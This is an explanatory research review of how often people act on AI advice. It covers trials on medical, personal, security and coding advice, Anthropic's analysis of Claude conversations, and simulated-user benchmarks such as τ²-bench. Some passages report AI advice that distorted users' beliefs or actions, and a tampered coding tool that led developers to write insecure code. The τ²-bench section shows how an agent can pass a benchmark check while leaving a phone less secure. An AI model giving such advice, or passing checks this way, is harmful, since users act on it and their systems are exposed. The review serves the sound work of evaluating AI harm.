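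Unlike a trial of medical advice, the experiment also had no control group that did the tasks without a chatbot. This matters most for the encryption task, where following the bad advice meant leaving the drive as it was. A person who got confused and gave up would therefore end with the same setting as one who was convinced. That happened to one participant, who left the drive unencrypted but said they had not finished the task. Some people would presumably also have chosen weak passwords without the chatbot.

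### What 2,302 people said they did

The UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger trial, but relied on what participants said afterwards (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). It recruited 2,302 UK residents who broadly matched the adult population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, then a widely used model, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to the same model about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group.

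The control group also received advice from an AI system, because the model offered tips even when the subject was a hobby. The difference of 16 percentage points is therefore between two kinds of AI conversation, and does not measure how many people would have taken the same steps without AI. Someone who already planned to see a doctor, for example, could truthfully report following advice to see one.

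Uptake was this high even though the researchers told participants that the advice came from an AI system and that they should treat it with caution. The label on the forum post at Meta was supposed to give a similar warning. The trial had no group without the warning, so the warning's effect is unknown.

Luettgau and colleagues also varied the model's instructions. Telling the model to be more careful or more concrete did not clearly change how many people reported following its advice. Giving it personal information about the participant raised the share from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. An AI agent that can inspect a company's systems might likewise give advice that seems more relevant and is easier to follow, but the trial did not cover technical advice.

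### How the trial graded stakes

People might follow most advice simply because most of it is trivial. To check, the researchers again used GPT-4o as an autograder, this time to pick out the most important piece of advice in each conversation and rate it on three scales.

| Scale | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence, 0 to 3 | Minor changes, such as reading something or a small purchase | Life-altering decisions, such as marriage or divorce |
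| Reversibility, 0 to 3 | Easy to undo, such as sending a message | Impossible to undo, such as some medical or legal decisions |
| Time needed, 0 to 4 | Up to five minutes | Eight hours or more |

They then combined the three ratings into one score with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation. Consequence and reversibility received almost equal weights (0.66 and 0.65), so a decision that was hard to undo counted for about as much as one with large consequences. Time received less weight (0.38).

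More than 60 percent of participants reported following advice even when the stakes were high or very high. Participants seemed slightly less likely to follow advice as the stakes rose, but the data were also consistent with no change. Very few conversations had stakes at the top of the scale, so the evidence is weakest there. Participants also chose their own problems, so those with high-stakes problems may differ from the rest in other ways.

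The scales would need changes before anyone could use them for advice about configurations. Opening a company folder to everyone takes a minute and is easy to undo, so it would score low on time and reversibility. But restoring the old permission does not recover files that someone has already copied. Evaluators would also have to rate whether the possible harm can be undone.

### Harmful messages that nobody saw

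The trial did not measure how often people follow harmful advice, because the researchers tried to remove such advice before participants saw it. A second autograder checked every message, and if it flagged one, GPT-4o wrote a replacement.

To build this filter, the researchers had licensed professionals, such as clinicians and career coaches, rate sample answers from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). They then trained a small language model to predict the ratings. The model was 96 percent accurate at separating safe answers (0 or 1) from clearly harmful ones (3 or 4), in a test that left out answers rated 2. It predicted the exact rating only 70 percent of the time. The experts often disagreed with each other, which suggests that the middle of the scale is hard to judge.

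The researchers reviewed the flagged messages by hand and found that 0.09 percent of all the model's messages potentially contained harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96 percent) would have received at least one such message. The share of participants is about ten times the share of messages because each conversation contained many messages. If every message had the same independent chance of being harmful, the chance of receiving at least one harmful message in a conversation of *n* messages would be 1 − (1 − 0.0009)^*n*, which reaches 0.96 percent when *n* is about 11. On the same assumption, someone who had ten conversations of that length would have about a 9 percent chance of receiving at least one.

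The rate per person is more useful for measuring harm that passes through people, since a single bad instruction can be enough to cause it. That rate may be too low, because the review covered only messages that the autograder had flagged, and any harmful messages it missed would have reached participants without being counted. Neither rate is very informative about technical advice, where an answer can sound harmless to a clinician or a career coach and still expose a database.

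The uptake figures therefore describe mostly sound advice. Following 75 percent of good advice may be sensible, but it does not show that the same people would have accepted 75 percent of the messages the filter removed. The Windows experiment did expose people to bad advice, but on only 30 tasks.

### Trust in AI compared with trust in experts

A pilot study at Utrecht University, described in *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions*, seems to point the other way. Participants read short scenarios, such as receiving a suspicious email or a request to approve a software update, each with one safe and one unsafe piece of advice. The researchers kept the wording the same for everyone but attributed the advice either to an AI system or to a human security adviser. People trusted identical advice less when they believed it came from AI.

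The announcement gives no sample size or figures, so the size of the difference is unknown. The design is still well suited to isolating the effect of the source, because nothing else changes. The UK trial and the Windows experiment cannot isolate that effect, because every participant in both received advice from an AI system.

The results are compatible because people can trust AI less than an expert and still follow most of what it tells them, particularly when no expert is available. The Utrecht participants could choose another piece of advice, while those in the Windows experiment had only the chatbot's. The Windows experiment also showed that people sometimes act on advice they distrust, so lower trust may not make them much less likely to follow it. An employer therefore could not rely on scepticism about AI to protect its systems.

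### Network engineers and security staff

No published study appears to have measured how often professional administrators carry out an AI system's advice. The Multiview experiment recorded what professionals changed on a test machine, but their written help came from web searches and an analysis tool.

Nakamura and Eguchi (2026), in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, came closest to measuring whether people follow an agent's advice. They gave a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 to 105 engineers building a large demonstration network for a 2025 trade exhibition in Tokyo: 27 senior engineers who ran the project, 41 junior engineers and 37 specialists from equipment makers. The chatbot could look up design documents and run commands to inspect live devices, but the researchers blocked it from changing any configuration to avoid disrupting the network. Engineers who wanted to use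 a configuration it suggested would have had to enter it themselves, as a human executor does.

The engineers often asked for such help. In the longest exchange on a single topic, a junior engineer set up a network switch and consulted the chatbot about each command, including those for user accounts, remote login and access rules. The chatbot was sometimes wrong. For example, it misidentified a router's operating system and gave an engineer commands for the wrong one.

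Nakamura and Eguchi reported whether engineers found the responses helpful, but not whether the engineers applied the suggestions. Engineers rated fewer than one response in ten, and they found 68.1 percent of those helpful. We don't know how they would have rated the rest. A rating also cannot replace a record of what the engineer changed, because an engineer might approve of a configuration without using it.

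Other recent studies of professionals cover attitudes. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), ten security experts tried a system that writes rules for detecting network intrusions, and rated their confidence in the model's awareness of context at an average of 3.4 out of 5. Security operations staff in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on AI as a greater concern than invented facts, yet many were willing to adopt AI because of competitive pressure. That study proposes an experiment in which senior and junior analysts would sort security alerts under time pressure, with and without AI. This experiment would help show whether experience protects people from bad advice, which the Windows experiment could not test.

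### Signs of action in real conversations

Records of ordinary use avoid the artificial setting of an experiment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models read the transcripts instead of people. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and then for signs that this had happened.

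They found such signs in two forms. In 0.048 percent of conversations (about 720), users had adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018 percent (about 270), users had done something that did not reflect their values. Typically, they had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

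These percentages are shares of all conversations, including the great majority in which Claude gave no harmful guidance, so they are not uptake rates and cannot be compared with the 75.6 percent in the UK trial. They are also probably too low, because some people never notice that anything went wrong and, as Sharma and colleagues point out, those who act on advice and regret it may never return to the conversation to say so.

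Configuration advice is largely missing from this analysis. The researchers were interested in decisions that involve personal values, so they first screened out purely technical use. An engineer who opened a database to the public on Claude's advice would normally not be counted. Technical conversations might contain more evidence that users acted on the advice than personal ones do, since users often paste error messages back into the chat. But an overly broad permission produces no error message, so the conversations would contain the least evidence of the most dangerous changes.

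Anthropic's later *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations and acknowledges the same gap, noting that transcripts limit what researchers can learn about how people acted afterwards. The company proposes follow-up interviews, which would add self-reports to the record of the advice.

### Logged action, self-report and stated intention

The studies use four kinds of evidence, which can give different answers about the same person.

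| Measure | Where researchers used it | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged action | Windows experiment | What the person did on the machine | Does not show why, or what they would have done without AI |
| Self-report | UK trial | What people say they did in their own lives | Faulty memory and the wish to give a welcome answer |
| Stated intention or trust | UK trial, Utrecht pilot, expert ratings | What people expect to do or think of the advice | People may act differently |
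| Traces in conversations | Analysis of Claude use | Actions that users mention afterwards | Misses everyone who does not mention them |

Stated intentions have some value. In the UK trial, participants who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report weeks later that they had. But both answers were self-reported, and a participant who wanted to appear consistent could have claimed to follow the advice without doing so. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of bias could affect their measure of uptake.

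The Windows experiment shows that intention and action can differ in both directions. One participant tried to follow the bad advice but misread the directions, so the setting stayed safe. A measure of intention would have counted this person as following the advice. The participant with little confidence in the firewall instructions followed them anyway, and a measure of trust would probably have counted that person as safe. But the researchers lost some of the machine logs, including this person's, so the evidence for the action is the participant's own account.

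Self-report is a particularly weak measure of whether people followed technical advice because they may not know what they changed. One participant in the Windows experiment tried to follow the chatbot's firewall instructions in the settings of an antivirus program, where they did not apply. The participant noticed that something was wrong, but if the program had offered a similar-looking option, they could have changed that instead and honestly reported that they had followed the advice.

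Logging what people do avoids that problem, but evaluators still have to decide what counts as following the advice. One participant who was told to leave the drive unencrypted encrypted only one folder, which neither accepts nor fully rejects the advice. Approval ratings, the easiest measure to collect, may even be higher when the potential for harm is greater. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

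## Comparing people with AI, people without it, and AI alone

To find out whether an AI system's advice leaves people better or worse off, researchers randomly divide participants into groups, called arms, and give the AI to only some arms. The difference in results between people with and without the AI is the effect of having it. The share of people who follow the advice does not show this effect, because someone who opens a folder to the whole company on an agent's recommendation might have done the same after a web search.

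Another arm, in which the AI system does the task alone, helps explain that effect. If the system does well alone but people using it do badly, the problem is probably in the exchange between them, such as people leaving out facts the system needs or misunderstanding its answer. If the system also does badly alone, the problem is more likely to be the advice itself. The most detailed published example of this comparison is a medical trial led by the University of Oxford.

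### How the Oxford trial worked

Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine falling ill at home and decide what to do. Their trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, appeared in Nature Medicine in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the right next step for each. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios included irrelevant details, such as what the student was studying, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

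For each scenario, participants chose the healthcare service they needed from five options, ranging from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The choice of service counted as correct only if it matched the three doctors' answer. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might plausibly have, and the researchers combined these lists into a gold standard for scoring the conditions participants named. Naming any one condition on the combined list was enough, and there was no penalty for wrong guesses.

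People in three arms had to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. The trial therefore compared AI with ordinary sources of help rather than with no help. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per arm.

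To test the models alone, the researchers gave each one the full text of the scenarios and the same two questions, and collected 60 responses per scenario.

### Where the correct answers were lost

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models, which implies a rate of roughly 48 percent at most. The control group was also more likely to name a dangerous condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag.

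Having a chatbot made no detectable difference to which healthcare service people chose. About 43 percent of responses were correct overall, and people in every arm tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, warned in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a model about symptoms "can be dangerous". Most people who used a chatbot chose the wrong service, but so did most of the control group. The evidence that chatbots made people worse off concerns only their understanding of what might be wrong.

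Because the researchers kept the conversations, they could also check how often a model had mentioned a relevant condition to the participant.

| Model | Relevant condition named by the model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in the conversation | Relevant condition in the participant's answer | Correct service chosen by the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% | 64.7% |
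| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% | 55.5% |

Correct answers were lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario, and participants often left it out of their answers even when the model had mentioned it. The second loss was larger for all three models, though only slightly for GPT-4o and Llama 3.

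Incomplete questions explain part of the loss during the conversation. The researchers read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user supplied more later. One person whose scenario described gallstones did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models also contributed. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words, and the model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency. However, only the person who received the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, so the model may have been reacting to a real difference. A doctor would probably have asked both people how the headache started. *LLMs for Medical Consultation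 Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the final one in 66 cases.

The loss after the conversation occurred instead because participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the right conditions from the model's suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0 percent of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that participants put in their answers, 38.7 percent were on the list.

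The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. It did not penalize wrong guesses, so a longer list had a better chance of including a correct condition, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models gave longer lists when working alone, some of their advantage came from that. The choice of service does not have this problem, because everyone had to pick one option. The gap on that question was much smaller, with the models alone correct in 56.3 percent of cases and their users in less than 44.2 percent.

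### Why other tests did not predict the result

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. On 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, the models usually scored above the human pass mark of 60 percent. In several cases a model scored more than 80 percent on questions about a condition while fewer than 20 percent of the people using it answered the matching scenario correctly. Patients simulated by GPT-4o did better than the human participants, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios people found hard.

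Exam questions contain every fact needed to answer them, but people asking for help often do not know which facts matter. Expert ratings of answers to security questions have a similar limit when the questions come from official help pages. For example, an employee who asks how to clear an "access denied" message may not mention who else uses the folder, even though the safest answer depends on it.

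### Trials with newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested were old by the time they published the trial. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether people using those models would do better.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on how urgently patients needed care. They were correct in 63.6 percent of cases under a constrained format and 70.1 percent under a more natural one. The measured accuracy of AI alone therefore depends partly on how researchers ask the question, and so does any comparison with human users.

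A larger trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, has finished. According to its registry entry, 6,360 people each read one of 48 short cases and answered first without help, then again after using either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. The researchers also tested four models alone and 33 experienced doctors. Because everyone answered twice, the researchers can count how many people changed a wrong answer to a right one after using the tool and how many did the reverse, which was not possible in the Oxford trial. The registry gives no results.

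Another trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, is recruiting participants to compare a standard chatbot with a redesigned one. The redesign is meant to address two problems seen at Oxford, where participants described symptoms incompletely and interpreted the advice poorly. If the redesigned chatbot helps, that would be evidence that some of the loss comes from the interface rather than from gaps in the model's medical knowledge.

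### How information sources affect developers' code

Computer security researchers were comparing sources of help before AI assistants existed. Acar and colleagues (2016) ran a laboratory study with 54 Android developers. According to the summary in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), developers who used Stack Overflow wrote the code that worked most often but was least secure, while those who used Android's official documentation wrote more secure code that worked less often.

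The Multiview experiment found a similar trade-off in fixes copied from forums. If evaluators had scored only whether the code worked, Stack Overflow would have looked like the best source.

The first user studies of AI coding assistants had conflicting results on security. Sandoval and colleagues (2023) had 58 students write a shopping list program in C, and found that those with an assistant produced severe security bugs at a rate at most 10 percent higher than those without. Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 students and professionals security-related tasks in three languages. Those with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to overestimate how secure it was. Asare and colleagues studied 25 people and found that they wrote more secure code with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot than without it on the harder of two problems, but not on the easier one.

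The tasks may explain much of this. Writing a shopping list program tests whether someone handles memory correctly, while Perry and colleagues chose problems in which security was the main difficulty. The participants and the models also differed, so the studies do not show which factor mattered. All of the studies used assistants that are now obsolete, so they are useful today mainly for their designs.

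### Recent studies of coding assistants

In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) recruited 159 developers through a freelancing site to build part of a web application with user accounts. One group used no AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. Two researchers checked each submission for common weaknesses, such as storing passwords unsafely, and scored its security from 0 to 5. The scores did not differ significantly between the groups, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code.

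The sample was only large enough to detect a medium-sized difference, so Jost and colleagues could have missed a smaller effect of Gemini. They also excluded 30 of the original 189 participants for breaking the rules on AI use, including seven who had used AI in the group that was not supposed to. Excluding people after assigning them to groups can make the groups less alike.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to configuration, the use of security APIs. These are ready-made functions that a programmer calls to encrypt data or check someone's identity. They have many options, and a wrong value can remove the protection. For example, a server proves its identity with a digital certificate. If a programmer sets a connection to trust every certificate, the program still connects, but an attacker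 can pose as the server and read the traffic.

Each of the 44 professional developers did one task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and the other without it. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a Gmail account with the user's consent, which required handling access permissions correctly. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and which one came with Copilot, so that half the developers had Copilot for each task. Everyone could search the internet and knew that the researchers would grade their work for security.

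Copilot helped developers write code that worked, especially on the more complex task, but did not significantly improve security. Only two developers explicitly considered security in their prompts, and many believed that their insecure code was secure. When the researchers later gave Copilot prompts aimed at specific security problems, it avoided some but not all of the mistakes. The poor result therefore came partly from what users asked for, as in the Oxford trial, and partly from Copilot's own limits.

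The table puts the five studies side by side.

| Study | Participants | Assistant | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | OpenAI's Codex | At most 10 percent more severe bugs |
| Perry and colleagues | 47 students and professionals | OpenAI's Codex | Less secure code |
| Asare and colleagues | 25 students and professionals | GitHub Copilot | More secure code on the harder problem only |
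| Jost and colleagues | 159 developers | Google's Gemini, free and paid | No significant difference |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | GitHub Copilot | No significant difference |

None of these studies was designed to measure the effect of deliberately bad advice, but Jost and colleagues describe an experiment by Oh and colleagues that was. Among the 30 professional developers in it, those whose coding tool an attacker had tampered with were more likely to write insecure code. Unlike the Windows experiment, it had a comparison group, so it can show that the tampering made a difference.

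### Keeping AI out of the control group

Control groups without AI are becoming difficult to arrange. In an early trial by Jost and colleagues, one developer withdrew after learning that they would have to work without AI, so the researchers hid the study's purpose from later participants. Mousavi and colleagues excluded five of the 49 people who finished their tasks, some because they appeared to have used AI when they should not have.

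A control group told to use a search engine today would probably read AI-written answers too, which would shrink the difference between the arms even if chatbots had a large effect. Bean and colleagues note that AI summaries in search results were still in limited use when they ran their trial.

One solution is to block AI on the equipment that participants use. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial of hands-on laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Both groups worked on the same biology tasks for eight weeks, and assessors who did not know who had used AI judged the results. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group. The difference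 was not statistically significant.

Only nine people completed those tasks, so the headline result is compatible with AI either helping or hindering participants. The trial is a good example of measuring how much AI helps an executor, because participants had to do the work themselves. Tests that require only answers can produce very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology problems they solved at a computer. The models alone often did better than the novices with AI, as in the Oxford trial.

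Configuration work falls between these cases because the person still has to make the change, but does so at a computer and needs no manual skill.

### What the design could show about configuration advice

No published study appears to have compared how people with an AI agent, people without one, and the agent alone change settings or permissions. The Multiview experiment did not test AI advice, the Windows experiment had no control group, and Mousavi and colleagues graded program code, not the settings of a running system.

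To test Meta's argument about human advice, researchers would have to have engineers answer the same questions for the control group, instead of giving that group a search engine, because the employee at Meta had asked on a forum. Acar and colleagues' study of information sources is the closest precedent, since it compared several kinds of help on the same work.

Results from the arm with the agent alone would also need to be interpreted differently here than in medicine. At Oxford, the models usually had the right answer, but it was lost in the exchange with people. When an agent recommends a dangerous permission, that exchange may prevent harm, because the person may fail to find the setting, choose a narrower one, or reject the advice, as some participants in the Windows experiment did. People with an agent could therefore leave a system safer than the agent alone would on some tasks and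 less safe on others. An average over all tasks could hide both effects, so researchers would need to report results separately for sound and unsound advice.

Evaluators would also need to count unfinished work, because many security mistakes can only occur once the basic code works, as Mousavi and colleagues point out. Suppose that 50 of 100 administrators finish a task without AI and 80 of 100 finish it with AI, and that half of the finished systems in both groups are insecure. AI has then raised the number of insecure systems from 25 to 40. But the 30 extra people who finished may have solved a problem that would otherwise have stopped them from working. Whether the AI made things worse depends on how much harm an unfinished task causes compared with an insecure system.

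Measuring actual harm requires many more cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 clinics in Kenya, where 103 clinicians treated 9,691 patients with or without AI assistance. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjustment, the odds of failure could plausibly have been anywhere from 45 percent lower with AI to 8 percent higher, so even a trial this large could not settle whether the AI helped. Serious harm from a single wrong setting may be rarer than a failed treatment, and researchers cannot leave company data exposed to see whether someone steals it. Those testing configuration advice would therefore probably have to examine the changed system for what could go wrong, rather than wait for harm to occur.

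## Tests in which a simulated user carries out the instructions

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers have a language model play the person instead. In most tests this simulated user only talks to the agent. To stand in for a human executor, it must also be able to carry out what the agent recommends.

### The phone-support tasks in τ²-bench

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, June 2025) is the clearest published example of this kind of test. Most of the team works at Sierra, a company that makes AI agents for customer service. In the benchmark's new telecom tasks, the agent works on a phone company's support desk. It has 13 tools for the company's own records, with which it can look up a customer, switch on roaming for a line or add data to a plan.

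The agent cannot operate the customer's phone. The simulated user has the 30 tools that read or change it, including tools for airplane mode, the SIM card and each app's permissions. To repair the phone, the agent has to tell the user which setting to change. The AI agent and the employee at Meta divided the work in the same way.

The phone is software that keeps track of its own settings. If the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the simulated user runs a tool to read the setting, then reports the result in ordinary language. Barres and colleagues instruct the simulated user never to invent such results.

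### Two players and a shared state

Barres and colleagues model the benchmark as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to describe several players who act in the same world but each see only part of it. They write it as (*S*, {*A*ᵢ}, {*O*ᵢ}, *T*, *R*, *U*, *M*), where *i* is either the agent or the user.

| Symbol | Meaning | Telecom example |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The state: the agent's database, the user's database and the history of the session | Customer records, phone settings, and everything said and done so far |
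| *A*ᵢ | Actions open to player *i*: calling one of their own tools or sending a message | The agent switches on roaming; the user turns off airplane mode |
| *O*ᵢ | What player *i* observes: a tool's result or the other player's message | The user reads the status bar; the agent reads the user's reply |
| *T* | The rule that turns a state and an action into a new state and a new observation | Turning off airplane mode changes the phone and updates the status bar |
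| *R* | The reward, a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the state | 1 if the phone has service at the end |
| *U* | The instructions: a scenario for the user and a policy for the agent | "You do not have access to wifi" |
| *M* | All the messages the players can send | "Could you check whether your airplane mode is on?" |

Only one player acts in each turn. The function *T* maps *S* × *A* to *S* × *O*, and *R* maps *S* to the interval [0, 1].

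The model represents most of the steps from advice to harm. The agent's message is the advice, the user's tool call is the action, and the user's database holds the changed system. The model includes harm only if the designers put it in *R*. If a phone works but has lost some protection, the test still gives full reward unless someone wrote a check for that protection.

### How one task works

Each task combines small problems, each defined by three kinds of function. Initialisation functions break something, solution functions are the tool calls that repair it, and assertion functions check the state at the end. The table shows these functions for two problems. The left column comes from a two-fault example task in the paper. The right column is this report's reconstruction of a missing app permission. Its repair comes from the support manual that Barres and colleagues give the agent, and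 its first and last entries follow the pattern of the paper's example.

| Function | No service | Picture messages fail |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | Turn on airplane mode; loosen the SIM card | Remove the messaging app's permission to use storage |
| Solution | Turn off airplane mode; reinsert the SIM card | Grant the messaging app the storage permission |
| Assertion | The service status is "connected" | The phone can send picture messages |

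In the second task, the simulated user would first complain that photos won't send. Several faults can cause this, so the agent would ask the user to check the signal, the mobile data, the type of network and then the app's permissions. The user would run the tool that lists the permissions and report that the storage permission is missing. The agent would recommend granting it, and the user would call the tool that does so. The grader would then run the assertion on the phone's state, regardless of what the agent and the user had said to each other.

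A program generates the tasks by picking at most one problem from each of 15 groups and joining their functions. It also confirms that the listed solution satisfies every assertion and that the task stays unsolved until the last solution step. The program produced 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues selected 114: 29 about lost service, 36 about mobile data and 49 about picture messages. They require between one and 12 repairs each.

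Each task is also randomly assigned one of three settings for the user's personality. The "easy" persona is a 41-year-old office administrator who is patient and knows the basic functions of a phone. The "hard" persona is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing and worries that restarting the phone will delete photos of the grandchildren. In the third setting, the user has no persona.

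The agents tended to do better with the office administrator than with the librarian. Surprisingly, with no persona they did about as poorly as with the librarian, or worse. The personas differ in how well they understand instructions and how anxious they are, but neither is described as doubting that the agent's advice is safe.

### The cost of guiding a user, in 2025 and now

In the 2025 experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 34 percent of the telecom tasks on a single attempt. It solved 74 percent of the retail tasks and 56 percent of the airline tasks; the user has no tools in either of these sets. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 42 percent of the telecom tasks, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49 percent. Success rates were close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

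Barres and colleagues also removed the simulated user and gave the agent all the tools, including those for the phone, to measure how much of the difficulty came from working through another person. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide a user, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. The Oxford trial similarly compared models alone with people using them, but its users were real people.

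The two conditions also differed in the information the agent started with. An agent working alone received a ticket that summarised the problem and stated when the customer would consider it solved, while an agent with a user had to find this out by asking. The drop in performance therefore reflects the difficulty of collecting information as well as that of getting someone else to make the changes.

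As a partial check, a third version of the test gave the agent the complete list of correct tool calls, so it only had to lead the user through them. Both models did better than in the normal version, and o4-mini improved more. Some of their failures with a user therefore came from not knowing the right repair.

These figures describe models from early 2025, and the gap has since closed for the best models. By November 2026, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 had each scored 99.1 percent on the telecom tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*. That is equivalent to failing one task in 114. A model that solves 99 percent of the tasks by guiding a user could gain at most one percentage point by doing everything itself.

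The result shows that current models can guide this simulated user through these repairs. It is weaker evidence that they can guide people, partly because the tasks and code have been public since 2025 and developers may have trained on similar material. The benchmark also no longer separates the best models from each other.

### What the check of the phone would miss

Barres and colleagues score the telecom tasks by checking the final state of the user's own device, a method that is rare among agent tests and well suited to advice. An agent gets no credit for claiming that the phone works. But the assertions cover only the repair, so the check can miss that the phone ended up less secure than before.

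The printed example's only assertion is that the service status is "connected". If the agent had the user turn off airplane mode and reinsert the SIM card, but also give the messaging app access to the camera and the location, the phone would connect and the task would still pass. Forum fixes for access-denied errors can look successful for the same reason.

In some tasks, the agent may have to remove a protection to pass. The support manual says a VPN, which encrypts a phone's internet traffic, can improve security. It also tells the agent to have the user disconnect a VPN that is slowing the connection. It does not tell the agent to explain what the user loses or to suggest reconnecting later. In a mobile data task, the customer is satisfied only when a speed test returns "excellent", so an agent that left a slow VPN on would fail.

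Disconnecting a slow VPN is a routine fix and often harmless. It matters more if an employer requires the VPN or if the user is hiding from someone who can watch the network. A grader can consider such facts only if the scenario includes them, and the paper's example scenarios do not.

The benchmark's software could support a stricter check. For the retail and airline tasks, it can compare the whole final database with the expected one. If designers applied this comparison to the phone, it would expose an extra permission, but it would still accept the disconnected VPN because that change is part of the expected repair. The format would also allow an assertion that the messaging app holds no unnecessary permissions, but the paper gives no example of one.

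### Mistakes by the simulated user

An agent can fail a task because the simulated user made a mistake. To measure how often this happens, two annotators reviewed each of 50 telecom conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the user. They looked for turns in which the user broke its instructions, misused a tool or continued the conversation unnaturally. They found eight errors, three of which were critical, meaning they made the task impossible for the agent to complete.

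The caption above these figures reports no critical errors, but this appears to be a slip, since the table and the main text both give a rate of 6 percent. In all eight cases described in the appendix, the user ended the conversation by signalling a transfer to a human colleague before the agent had made the transfer. This was a critical error only when the task required a transfer. With only 50 conversations, the true rate of critical errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 percent.

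The simulated users in the retail and airline tasks did worse, making critical errors in 12 and 13 percent of conversations. Barres and colleagues attribute the improvement to the phone, which limits what the user can do and gives it real results to report. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

"Error" here means a departure from the script, so the error rate does not measure how closely the simulated user resembles a person. The script requires the user to obey the agent. The user may call a tool only when the agent asks for it, and in the printed tasks it must "follow their guidance but express mild frustration after the first unsuccessful attempt". It can refuse when the scenario allows it, as when a customer does not want to change their data plan, but refusing to disconnect its VPN for safety reasons would normally break the rules.

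### Scoring harm in simulated conversations

τ²-bench lets the user act but does not score harm. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *HAICOSYSTEM*, made the opposite choice. Their simulated users talk to an agent that has tools, and a language model then rates the harm that could result from the whole interaction. The 92 scenarios cover seven areas, including healthcare, finance and education. In one, smoke appears in the kitchen of a house that an AI agent manages, and the user tries to convince the agent that there is no fire.

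The rating has five scales, each running from −10 (the highest risk) to 0 (none). Four cover general kinds of risk: unsafe operation of systems, harmful content, harm to society, and violations of law or rights. The fifth uses a checklist, written for the scenario, of outcomes the agent should achieve and outcomes it should avoid. An episode counts as risky if any score is below zero.

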